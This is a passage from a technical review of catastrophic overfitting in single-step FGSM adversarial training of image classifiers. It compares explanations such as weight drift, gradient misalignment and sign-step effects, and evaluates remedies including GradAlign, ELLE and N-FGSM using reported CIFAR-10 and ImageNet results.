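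The remedy did not work for plain FGSM training, the method on which Pan had studied the collapse. The average itself lost robustness over time, which Pan attributes to a persistent bias in the drift. The account of unbiased drift therefore fails over a full run of plain FGSM training, even though its main measurements came from that method.

All of Pan's comparisons with the average also depend on recomputing the batch normalisation statistics. Batch normalisation layers rescale a network's internal values using stored means and variances, which do not fit averaged weights. Pan recomputed them on 4,096 training images before every evaluation and reports that the effect disappears entirely without this step. The correction is reasonable, since the averaged network otherwise performs at chance level, but it is an extra condition on a result from one author, one architecture and one dataset.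 Pan also found that adding measurements during training changed which seeds collapsed.

### Tiny gradients and large updates

In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) attribute the suddenness of the collapse to the sign function in FGSM. If a gradient entry is close to zero, a tiny change in the weights can reverse its sign, and FGSM then moves that pixel value by the full ε in the opposite direction. Robust networks tend to have many gradient entries near zero, which could explain why the problem appears late in training.

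Their derivation treats the FGSM perturbation δ as a function of the weights W. The full derivative of the training loss then has two parts:

$$\frac{d}{dW}\,\ell(x+\delta(W);W)=\Big(\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial W}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_x\ell+\nabla_W\ell$$

The sign function jumps at zero, so the first part becomes infinite if the gradient entry for some pixel value is zero at the image, is nonzero at the perturbed image, and depends on the weights. At a minimum of the full objective the two parts cancel, so the second part, which training uses to update the weights, would also have to be huge.

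I doubt this last step. Training holds the perturbation fixed when it updates the weights, so the updates use only the second part and are not directed toward a point where the two parts cancel. The second part also remains finite. The derivation shows that the FGSM objective is not smooth near such weights, but it does not show that the computed updates become large.

Suppose that a third of the gradient entries are close to zero and that a small weight update flips the sign of half of them. The new FGSM perturbation would differ from the old one at about one in six pixel values. An update that barely changed the network would therefore noticeably change its training examples.

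Golgooni and colleagues measured how far three convolutional filters moved in each epoch of random-start FGSM training on CIFAR-10. The movement jumped in the epoch of the collapse, and so did the epoch-to-epoch change in the perturbations for a fixed batch. When they set the smallest 35% of the gradient entries to zero during training, the perturbations no longer jumped. But that run did not collapse, so it would probably have shown no jump whatever kept it stable. With only one measurement per epoch, the large weight changes could as easily have followed the collapse as started it.

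Li, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Subspace Adversarial Training*, recorded statistics after every update. One of their random-start FGSM runs collapsed in epoch 64. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights separately for each image in a fixed batch of 256 training images. The average length of these gradients had been almost constant, then rose abruptly. They report that this rise coincided with the fall in accuracy under PGD, not that it came first.

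Their explanation may reconcile a steady training loss with large gradients. The gradients of individual images can be large but point in different directions, so they largely cancel in the batch average. When Li and colleagues cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 just before epoch 64, the collapse came noticeably later. Smaller steps would slow both a random drift and a growing instability, so this result does not distinguish between them.

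They then retrained the network from its starting point, but only along 80 directions that captured most of the movement of its weights in checkpoints saved before the collapse. The network no longer collapsed, and its robust accuracy rose from about 40% to nearly 50%. This supports Pan's view that a collapsing network leaves the region in which it has been training. But the result is also consistent with the curvature explanation, because a network with 80 adjustable directions instead of millions has less freedom to develop a highly curved loss.

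Li and colleagues found that accuracy on clean training images dropped as the collapse occurred, while Pan found that clean accuracy rose. Li and colleagues used a random start and a different learning rate schedule, and they do not mention recomputing the batch normalisation statistics before measuring clean accuracy. During FGSM training those statistics come from perturbed images, so they might be a poor fit for clean images just when the two kinds of image begin to differ most.

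### Which layers change first

The groups also disagree about where in the network the change starts. Lin and colleagues compared layers 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 at peak robustness, at the onset of the collapse and after it, and found that the early layers became sensitive first.

This is the best evidence that the collapse begins near the input, but three snapshots from a run at 16/255 give only a rough order of events. The plots show how sensitive the loss is to each layer's weights, not how far those weights have moved. Even a small change in an early layer alters the input to every later one.

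Pan measured how much the weights changed between a healthy checkpoint and a collapsed one, and found 58% of the total squared change in eight large tensors in the last two of the network's four stages. A standard ResNet-18 has about 92% of its weights in the eight largest convolutions of those two stages. If these are the tensors Pan means, they hold a much smaller share of the change than of the weights, and the average weight elsewhere moved about three times as far. Pan's result would then agree with the earlier finding, despite seeming to contradict it.

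No small set of layers accounts for the whole collapse. Pan restored the 20% of tensors with the largest squared change to their healthy values. This raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network.

Lin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by intervening in training. They perturbed the weights of each layer in the direction that raises the loss, with larger perturbations in the earlier layers. At 16/255 this prevented the collapse of random-start FGSM training and raised AutoAttack accuracy from 0% to 15.7%. Perturbing only the first layer did not prevent the collapse. Perturbing all layers equally prevented it but substantially reduced clean accuracy.

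### Cause, symptom or both

The weights determine the loss as a function of the pixels, so the gradients at an image can change direction only if the weights change. Misalignment therefore always results from weight changes, and showing that the weights drift does not refute the curvature explanation. The open question is whether misalignment also helps destroy robustness or merely accompanies its loss.

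Pan's result suggests that nonlinearity of the loss contributes to the drift. Along a direction in weight space, the FGSM loss can stay flat while robustness falls steeply only if FGSM misses the damaging perturbations. If FGSM still found them, its loss would rise as robustness fell, and training would push the weights back. FGSM can miss much stronger perturbations only if the loss is far from linear inside the ball. The training loss does not reflect the drift because the training attack has stopped working, as in the curvature explanation.

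The recoveries that Li and colleagues produced with PGD also support this. They kept the network and its weights and changed only the attack, and robustness returned within a few batches. Drift alone would not predict this unless the new attack made the damage show up in the training loss again. Pan's reset shows that restoring earlier weights can also work, which is unsurprising because the loss the attack uses is nearly linear at those weights.

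I therefore think misalignment is both an early symptom of changing weights and a cause of much of what follows. The evidence for the first claim is that the two groups agree on the order of events. The evidence for the second is the argument about the attack, together with the PGD recoveries, and I think it is stronger. Neither claim explains why the weights start to move towards a curved loss after many sound epochs. Random drift, unstable attack signs and changes in the early layers are all plausible triggers, and they may act together.

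A more direct experiment would copy a network at the batch where its alignment begins to fall, then continue training one copy with FGSM, one with PGD, and one with FGSM at a much lower learning rate. If the PGD copy stayed robust while its weights moved as far as those of the FGSM copy, the failing attack would be necessary for the collapse and the distance moved would not explain it. None of these groups reports such an experiment. In the closest one, Li and colleagues switched to PGD only after robustness had dropped.

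## Making the loss straighter or the step shorter

Without an experiment that splits one network into copies as its gradients begin to turn, the best causal evidence comes from changes to the training method. If curvature explains the collapse, a shorter step should prevent or delay it, because the error of a linear approximation grows with the square of the step's length. A penalty on nonlinearity should also work, even at full step length. Experiments support both predictions, but in one study perturbations longer than those of FGSM prevented the collapse, and in another, changing the norm that limits the attack did. The success of a penalty is also weaker evidence about the cause than it seems.

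Unless noted otherwise, robust accuracy in this section means accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

### Why a random start helps

Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that a random start helps mainly because it shortens the training perturbation. For an image with d pixel values and a step size α of at most 2ε, they derive the average squared length of a random-start FGSM perturbation:

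$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta_{\text{RS}}\|_2^2=d\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}\right)$$

The noise in each pixel value is uniform between −ε and ε. If the gradient entry is positive, the step adds α, so the total change is uniform between α − ε and α + ε. Clipping then lowers every change above ε to ε, which affects a share α/(2ε) of the cases. Averaging the squared change after clipping gives the expression in brackets, and a negative gradient entry gives the same result by symmetry.

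With the recommended step of 1.25ε, the bracket equals about 0.79ε². Its square root, 0.89ε, is the typical change per pixel value, or about 7/255 when ε is 8/255. With a step of 2ε the bracket is exactly ε², so the random start does not shorten the perturbation. This fits the results of Wong and colleagues at 8/255, where random-start training worked with steps of 8/255 and 10/255 but collapsed with a step of 16/255.

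The proof assumes that the noise at each pixel value is independent of the gradient's sign there. This is reasonable for a nearly linear loss, but on a strongly curved loss the noise can determine the sign. If every gradient entry had the same sign as the noise, a step of 1.25ε would move every pixel value to the boundary of the ball, giving the perturbation its maximum length.

If the random start works only by shortening the perturbation, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should work as well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with five random seeds and early stopping. Robust accuracy was 36.35% with full-step FGSM, 45.35% with the 7/255 step and 45.60% with random-start FGSM. The shorter step alone therefore gave nearly all the benefit of the random start.

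Early stopping weakens this evidence, because it can select a network saved just before a collapse. The same researchers could train with plain FGSM to the end only up to a radius of 6/255, so some of the runs with a 7/255 step may have collapsed later. Their results at other radii also suggest that step length isn't the only factor, because random-start FGSM worked up to a radius of 9/255, where it typically changes each pixel value by 8/255, and plain FGSM collapses with a step of that size.

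In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) shortened random-start FGSM perturbations more drastically by multiplying them by random numbers between 0 and 1, which cuts the average squared length to a third. Training did not collapse at any radius they tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN. The method also outperformed that of Kim and colleagues, which tries several points along the attack direction to find a suitable length for each image.

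The longest safe step varies between networks. When de Jorge and colleagues trained VGG-16, an older architecture without skip connections, plain FGSM gave 44.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 and collapsed only at 10/255. Besides reducing the linear approximation error, shortening the step makes the training examples easier and leaves none in the outer part of the ball, so the network is less robust at the full radius than one trained with PGD.

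### Training only on the corners of the ball

Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helps because it adds training examples from inside the perturbation ball, whereas plain FGSM trains the network only at the corners.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the explanation of Wong and colleagues by training on PGD perturbations moved to a corner of the ball, so that every pixel value changed by exactly ε up or down. At 8/255, the network reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training, a difference within the variation between seeds. A network can therefore become robust throughout the ball without ever training on an interior point, which refutes the explanation.

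Training did not collapse in this experiment, even though the corner perturbations were exactly as long as those of FGSM. The difference is that PGD had used ten gradients to choose the corner, while FGSM uses one. A long perturbation is therefore harmful only when the attack extrapolates from a single gradient, as one would expect if the linear approximation were at fault.

### Penalising changes in the gradient's direction

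Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which keeps the full FGSM step and adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\ell(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}})+\lambda\,\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x),\,\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta)\big)\Big]$$

Here η is a random point in the ball, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. Minimising it requires differentiating those gradients with respect to the weights. This extra pass, called double backpropagation, makes training about three times slower than with FGSM alone.

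For comparison, they combined FGSM with two older penalties. One is the squared length of the gradient at the image. The other, CURE, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, is the squared length of the difference between the gradients at the image and at its FGSM example. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without early stopping, averaged over five seeds.

| Training method | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
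|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Random-start FGSM | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with gradient-length penalty | 46.69% | 13.64% (± 11.2) |
| FGSM with CURE | 47.25% | 25.38% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% (± 14.0) |
| Two-step PGD with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign greatly raised accuracy where training would otherwise have collapsed, but did not help elsewhere. It slightly lowered the accuracy of two-step PGD training at 8/255, where that method is stable, and roughly tripled it at 16/255, where some runs collapse. This is consistent with GradAlign preventing a specific failure rather than improving robustness in general. Under AutoAttack, the GradAlign accuracies fell to 44.54% at 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255, so the networks are robust, though less so at 16/255 than PGD attacks suggest.

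At 16/255, some runs collapsed when the penalty strength λ was small, none did at λ = 2, and accuracy declined slowly as λ grew further. This graded response is better causal evidence than a single successful setting would be.

The gradient-length penalty is harder to explain. If the loss is quadratic, shrinking the gradient without reducing the curvature makes FGSM overshoot sooner. The penalty should therefore make matters worse, unless it also reduces the curvature or works in some other way. It still prevented the collapse at 8/255. At 16/255 it was unreliable, while the two penalties that compare gradients at different points were stable.

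GradAlign also prevented the collapse at 24/255 and 32/255, but this is weak evidence. At 32/255 there was little robustness to lose, since robust accuracy was 12.93% and a network that always gives the same answer would score 10%. Clean accuracy was 23.07%. On SVHN at 12/255, GradAlign reached 24.04%, compared with 38.32% for PGD-10 training and 18.50% for always predicting the most common digit.

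Runs of up to 200 epochs at 8/255 are more informative, since long training makes collapse more likely. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse in such runs with GradAlign. But when de Jorge and colleagues used the 200-epoch schedule of Rice and colleagues, the recommended λ of 0.2 did not prevent collapse, and they had to raise it to 0.632. The tendency to collapse appears to continue throughout training, so a λ that is large enough for 30 epochs may be too small for 200.

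### Five penalties on the same network

Abad Rocamora and colleagues designed ELLE, a regulariser that avoids double backpropagation. It penalises the square of their gradient-free linear approximation error, which needs only three extra loss values per image. Training with ELLE took 6.3 minutes, compared with 5.1 for FGSM and 15.9 for GradAlign.

They compared ELLE and an adaptive version, ELLE-A, with GradAlign, CURE and LLR, a penalty that Qin and colleagues based on the largest linear approximation error in the ball. To save time, they measured the LLR error at a random point instead of searching for the point where it is largest. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with clean accuracy in brackets, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs.

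| Training method | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with LLR | 42.18% (75.02%) | 16.92% (42.81%) |
| FGSM with CURE | 43.60% (77.74%) | 18.25% (52.49%) |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 44.66% (80.50%) | 17.46% (44.35%) |
| FGSM with ELLE | 42.78% (80.13%) | 18.28% (59.73%) |
| FGSM with ELLE-A | 44.32% (79.81%) | 18.03% (59.21%) |
| Ten-step PGD | 46.95% (79.11%) | 24.77% (59.64%) |

Plain FGSM training fell to 0% robust accuracy at 8/255, and all five penalties prevented this. The penalties measure nonlinearity in different ways: GradAlign uses only the gradient's direction, CURE also uses its length, and ELLE uses no gradients. So an accidental property of one penalty is unlikely to explain the result.

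All the penalties trailed PGD-10 training, by 2 to 5 points at 8/255 and 6 to 8 points at 16/255. A straighter loss stops the collapse but does not make one gradient step as good as ten. The attack may still miss stronger perturbations at the larger radius, or the penalty may constrain the network more than PGD training does. GradAlign's clean accuracy at 16/255 was low and had a standard deviation of 15 points, which suggests that constraining the network too much is at least part of the reason.

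Training does not need a constant linearity penalty, since FGSM training went 15 epochs without catastrophic overfitting at about ten times the linear error of ELLE training. ELLE-A therefore starts with no penalty, switches it to full strength when the linear error rises unusually far, and then lets it decay. It avoided catastrophic overfitting and scored 1.5 points higher than ELLE at 8/255.

Of these methods, ELLE-A also comes closest to testing timing, because its penalty reaches full strength only after nonlinearity has begun to rise. Its success suggests that nonlinearity rises early enough for an intervention on it to work. If robustness had already been lost by then for some other reason, penalizing nonlinearity alone should have been too late.

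The penalties are not equally reliable in other settings. Pan reprints results from a 2026 benchmark of training methods in which GradAlign averaged 47.99% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 (standard deviation 0.62), while ELLE averaged 32.46% (standard deviation 25.27). Two runs at 47% and one at 3% would give roughly ELLE's mean and standard deviation.

The benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, so a run that failed so badly had probably looked robust to PGD-10. ELLE's mean accuracy under a second strong attack was 39.77%, and the seven-point gap between the two strong attacks also suggests gradient masking. A small linear error at random points may therefore not guarantee a well-behaved loss at the points an attack reaches.

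### Longer perturbations that do not cause a collapse

The main result against the length explanation comes from a method called N-FGSM. de Jorge and colleagues add uniform noise of up to 2ε to each image, twice as much as a random start allows, and take an FGSM step of size ε from the noisy image. They do not clip the result, so a pixel value can change by as much as 3ε. The average squared length is

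$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta_{\text{N}}\|_2^2=d\left(\frac{(2\varepsilon)^2}{3}+\varepsilon^2\right)=\frac{7}{3}\,d\,\varepsilon^2,$$

which makes the typical change per pixel value 1.53ε, compared with 0.89ε for random-start FGSM. Yet N-FGSM does not collapse on CIFAR-10 at any radius up to 16/255. Its robust accuracy was 48.12% at 8/255 and 27.67% at 16/255, about the same as that of GradAlign in their runs, at a third of the cost.

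Taken alone, this refutes the claim that a random start works simply by shortening the perturbation. But the perturbation's total length is not quite the right quantity for judging a linear approximation, because random-start FGSM and N-FGSM compute their gradients at the noisy image, and the approximation has to hold from there to the training example. The table compares both distances, as root-mean-square changes per pixel value in units of ε. The distances from the point where the gradient is computed come from the same kind of calculation as the formula for the perturbation's length.

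| Training attack | Distance from the original image | Distance from the point where the attack computes its gradient | Outcome on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.00 | 1.00 | Collapse |
| Random-start FGSM, step 1.25ε | 0.89 | 0.95 | No collapse |
| Random-start FGSM, step 2ε | 1.00 | 1.15 | Collapse |
| N-FGSM | 1.53 | 1.00 | No collapse |

Neither distance distinguishes the methods that collapse from those that do not. FGSM and N-FGSM extrapolate the same distance from a single gradient, but only FGSM collapses. The noise in N-FGSM must therefore change the network during training.

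The interaction between noise and step size supports this, since more noise allowed a longer step. Without noise, training collapsed at a step of ε. With noise of up to 0.5ε, it was stable at a step of ε but collapsed at 1.25ε. With noise of up to ε, it was stable at 1.25ε, giving 49.68%, but collapsed at 1.5ε.

de Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise implicitly makes the loss smoother. They plotted the loss of the trained networks around a test image, and the surface of the N-FGSM network was about as flat and regular as that of the GradAlign network. Networks trained with FGSM or random-start FGSM had highly distorted surfaces. Curvature also stayed limited when Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tracked it under the same kind of noise. N-FGSM is therefore evidence against the length explanation, but it agrees with the broader claim that training stays sound when the loss stays close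 to linear.

Noise also protects less reliably than an explicit penalty. de Jorge and colleagues had to double the noise for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, and on SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255 they had to shorten the step instead. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that N-FGSM collapsed on CIFAR-100 above 18/255. With a 200-epoch schedule, it also collapsed on CIFAR-10 at 18/255 and above, and on SVHN at 8/255 and above. A WideResNet trained with N-FGSM for 200 epochs at 26/255 had 0.00% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 14.25% for one trained with ELLE. Adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM prevented the collapse in every setting they tried.

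de Jorge and colleagues also help to resolve the puzzle of the ImageNet runs at 6/255 in which Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw random-start FGSM collapse but not plain FGSM. In the later experiments, plain FGSM collapsed to 0.08% at that radius, while random-start FGSM reached 16.49% and N-FGSM 17.12%. The later training did not resize the images in stages, so the earlier result probably reflects the training schedule or chance, and is not a general exception.

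### Whether high linearity is necessary

Sivashankar claims that high linearity may be sufficient to prevent the collapse but is not necessary. The evidence comes from a small network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. Sivashankar trained it with GradAlign, with a penalty that pushes the weight matrices of the fully connected layers towards orthogonality, with both penalties, and with neither. Robustness was measured with PGD-10 on 1,000 test images.

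Without GradAlign, robust accuracy kept rising after gradient alignment had fallen considerably. It declined later, between about epochs 20 and 60 in the version without any penalty, and then recovered while alignment was almost zero. With GradAlign, alignment stayed high and robust accuracy never declined.

The recovery is the most surprising result and the least well supported. PGD-10 relies on gradients, which are a poor guide when alignment is near zero, so the measured robustness may be partly gradient masking. AutoAttack would have been a much better test. The network is also very small for this radius, and a network that makes nearly the same prediction for every image can have low alignment just because its gradients are tiny. The published curves show one run per setting, and Sivashankar acknowledges that the network could not match the performance of larger ones.

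Even if the result holds, it does not contradict the curvature explanation. FGSM can be optimal on a strongly curved loss, such as the one-pixel loss that bends upwards, so low alignment does not imply that the attack must fail. It would count against the explanation if a network lost its robustness to PGD while its loss stayed nearly linear throughout the ball, but in these experiments robustness declined only in the runs where alignment had fallen.

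Robustness and alignment fell at different times, unlike in the ResNet-18 of Andriushchenko and Flammarion. The delay still suggests that low alignment makes a collapse possible but not immediate. The threshold may depend on the size of the network, as it seems to depend on the architecture in the experiments on step length.

### Gradients concentrated on a few pixel values

A rival account puts the trouble in the sign step. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, argue that the collapse happens when a few pixel values carry most of the gradient and FGSM nevertheless moves every value by the full ε. They measure concentration by the participation ratio, a quantity borrowed from quantum physics:

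$$\text{PR}_1=\left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2$$

The ratio PR₁ equals the number of pixel values d if all gradient entries have the same magnitude, and 1 if only one entry is nonzero. It also determines the angle θ between the gradient and its sign vector, since cos θ = √(PR₁/d). This angle would be about 37 degrees if the entries followed a normal distribution, and about 72 degrees if a tenth of them had equal magnitude and the rest were negligible.

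In an FGSM run with a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio dropped sharply at the onset of the collapse. Mehouachi and Jabari therefore replace the FGSM step with one that moves a pixel value less if its gradient entry is small:

$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

This perturbation increases a linear loss the most when ε limits its ℓp norm, a measure of length that depends on a number p. At p = 2 it is parallel to the gradient, and as p grows it approaches the FGSM perturbation. If one gradient entry is a tenth the size of another, its pixel value changes 10% as much at p = 2, 46% as much at p = 4 and 93% as much at p = 32.

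No fixed value of p worked well. At 8/255, networks trained with p = 2 or 4 were stable but reached only 20% to 40% robust accuracy. With p of 32 or more, they became more robust at first and then collapsed on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, they collapsed from p = 16 upward. The final method chooses p for each image, lowering it when the gradient is concentrated, so that the angle between the perturbation and the gradient shrinks by a set fraction. This fraction is 1% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on CIFAR-100.

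This prevented the collapse in 200-epoch runs on both datasets without noise or a penalty. On ImageNet at 6/255 it gave 19.79% robust accuracy. The N-FGSM figure of 17.12% comes from de Jorge and colleagues, who used a different training schedule, so the comparison is not controlled.

A concentrated gradient cannot by itself make FGSM fail, because on a linear loss FGSM finds the worst perturbation however unequal the gradient entries are. Concentration matters only if the loss also bends. Perturbing the pixel values with tiny gradient entries then contributes little gain but adds to the distance over which the loss can curve, as in the two-pixel example. The account is best read as a claim about where curvature makes FGSM fail, not as an alternative to curvature.

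Lowering p also shortens the perturbation, because the ℓp ball lies inside the cube that FGSM uses with the same ε. For a CIFAR-10 image, the longest perturbation allowed has 78% of the Euclidean length of an FGSM perturbation at p = 32 and 60% at p = 16. Both are shorter than an FGSM step of 7/255 at a radius of 8/255, which has 88% of that length. The experiments with fixed p therefore cannot show whether the better angle or the shorter step delays the collapse.

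The comparison that inspired the account has the same problem. Mehouachi and Jabari saw no collapse when they trained with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length, where the one-step attack follows the gradient rather than its signs. Their limit was 32/255 for the whole image, about a fourteenth of the length of an FGSM perturbation at 8/255. When de Jorge and colleagues raised the limit until the perturbations were as long as FGSM's, training collapsed too. Collapse can therefore happen without the sign step, though the sign step may make it more likely.

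Their theory assumes that the loss is convex around each image, so that it lies on or above its linear approximation. This appears to hold in the healthy networks they plotted, but it fails in a collapsed network whose loss is lower at the FGSM example than at the original image, because a convex loss must rise along the FGSM step. The theory therefore describes training before the collapse better than the collapse itself.

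### Why a successful penalty does not identify the cause

A mathematical bound partly explains why linearity penalties succeed. If γ is the largest linear approximation error in the ball, the loss at the FGSM example is within 2γ of the worst loss there. A penalty that kept γ small at every training image would therefore prevent the training attack from failing, whatever had started to weaken it. Experiments are still useful evidence because the penalties measure nonlinearity at only a few points, which does not guarantee a small γ.

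A linearity penalty can prevent the collapse without acting on its original cause. That cause might be a drift in the weights, as Pan proposes, the network starting to combine features, or the growth of a noise-sensitive filter like the one in the four-filter network. Each of these changes can disable FGSM only by making the loss nonlinear somewhere in the perturbation ball. A linearity penalty would counteract all three, so its success does not show which one happens in ordinary training. It does support the claim that nonlinearity is a necessary link between the original change and the drop in robustness.

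Penalties also restrict a network in ways unrelated to the attack. In Sivashankar's runs, GradAlign made the weight matrices considerably more orthogonal, although it does not target them. De Jorge and colleagues found that GradAlign turned a WideResNet into a nearly constant classifier on SVHN at radii of 6/255 and above. The degenerate solution that Tramèr and colleagues described requires a flexible network, so almost any restriction could prevent the network from learning it.

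Some treatments deliberately combine several changes. SEAT, the method of Li and Yu, penalises the linear approximation error, computes the attack with a different loss function, and in its best version also uses flooding, which stops the training loss from falling below a set level. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SEAT reached 50.9% robust accuracy with flooding and 49.6% without it. Flooding may itself discourage a collapse, since a weak attack lowers the training loss less when that loss cannot approach zero. It is therefore hard to tell from the combined result which component prevents the collapse.

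Methods that seem to ignore linearity are not clean counterexamples either. Pan's training method has no explicit linearity penalty, but it penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that such penalties push the network towards being constant near each image, which is a special case of being linear. Two earlier methods of the same kind, GAT and NuAT, prevented catastrophic overfitting at 8/255 but scored only 1.25% and 3.29% at 16/255 in tests by de Jorge and colleagues. Adding N-FGSM's noise raised these scores to 27.87% and 29.19%.

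A proper control would restrict the network about as much as GradAlign does, but without straightening the loss. Two experiments come close, though neither matched the strength of its penalty to GradAlign's. Sivashankar's orthogonality penalty constrained the weights but did not keep gradient alignment high, and robustness still declined. Zhao and colleagues found that an ordinary penalty on the size of all weights also failed to prevent the collapse. Both results suggest that restricting a network is not enough unless the restriction also keeps the loss close to linear.
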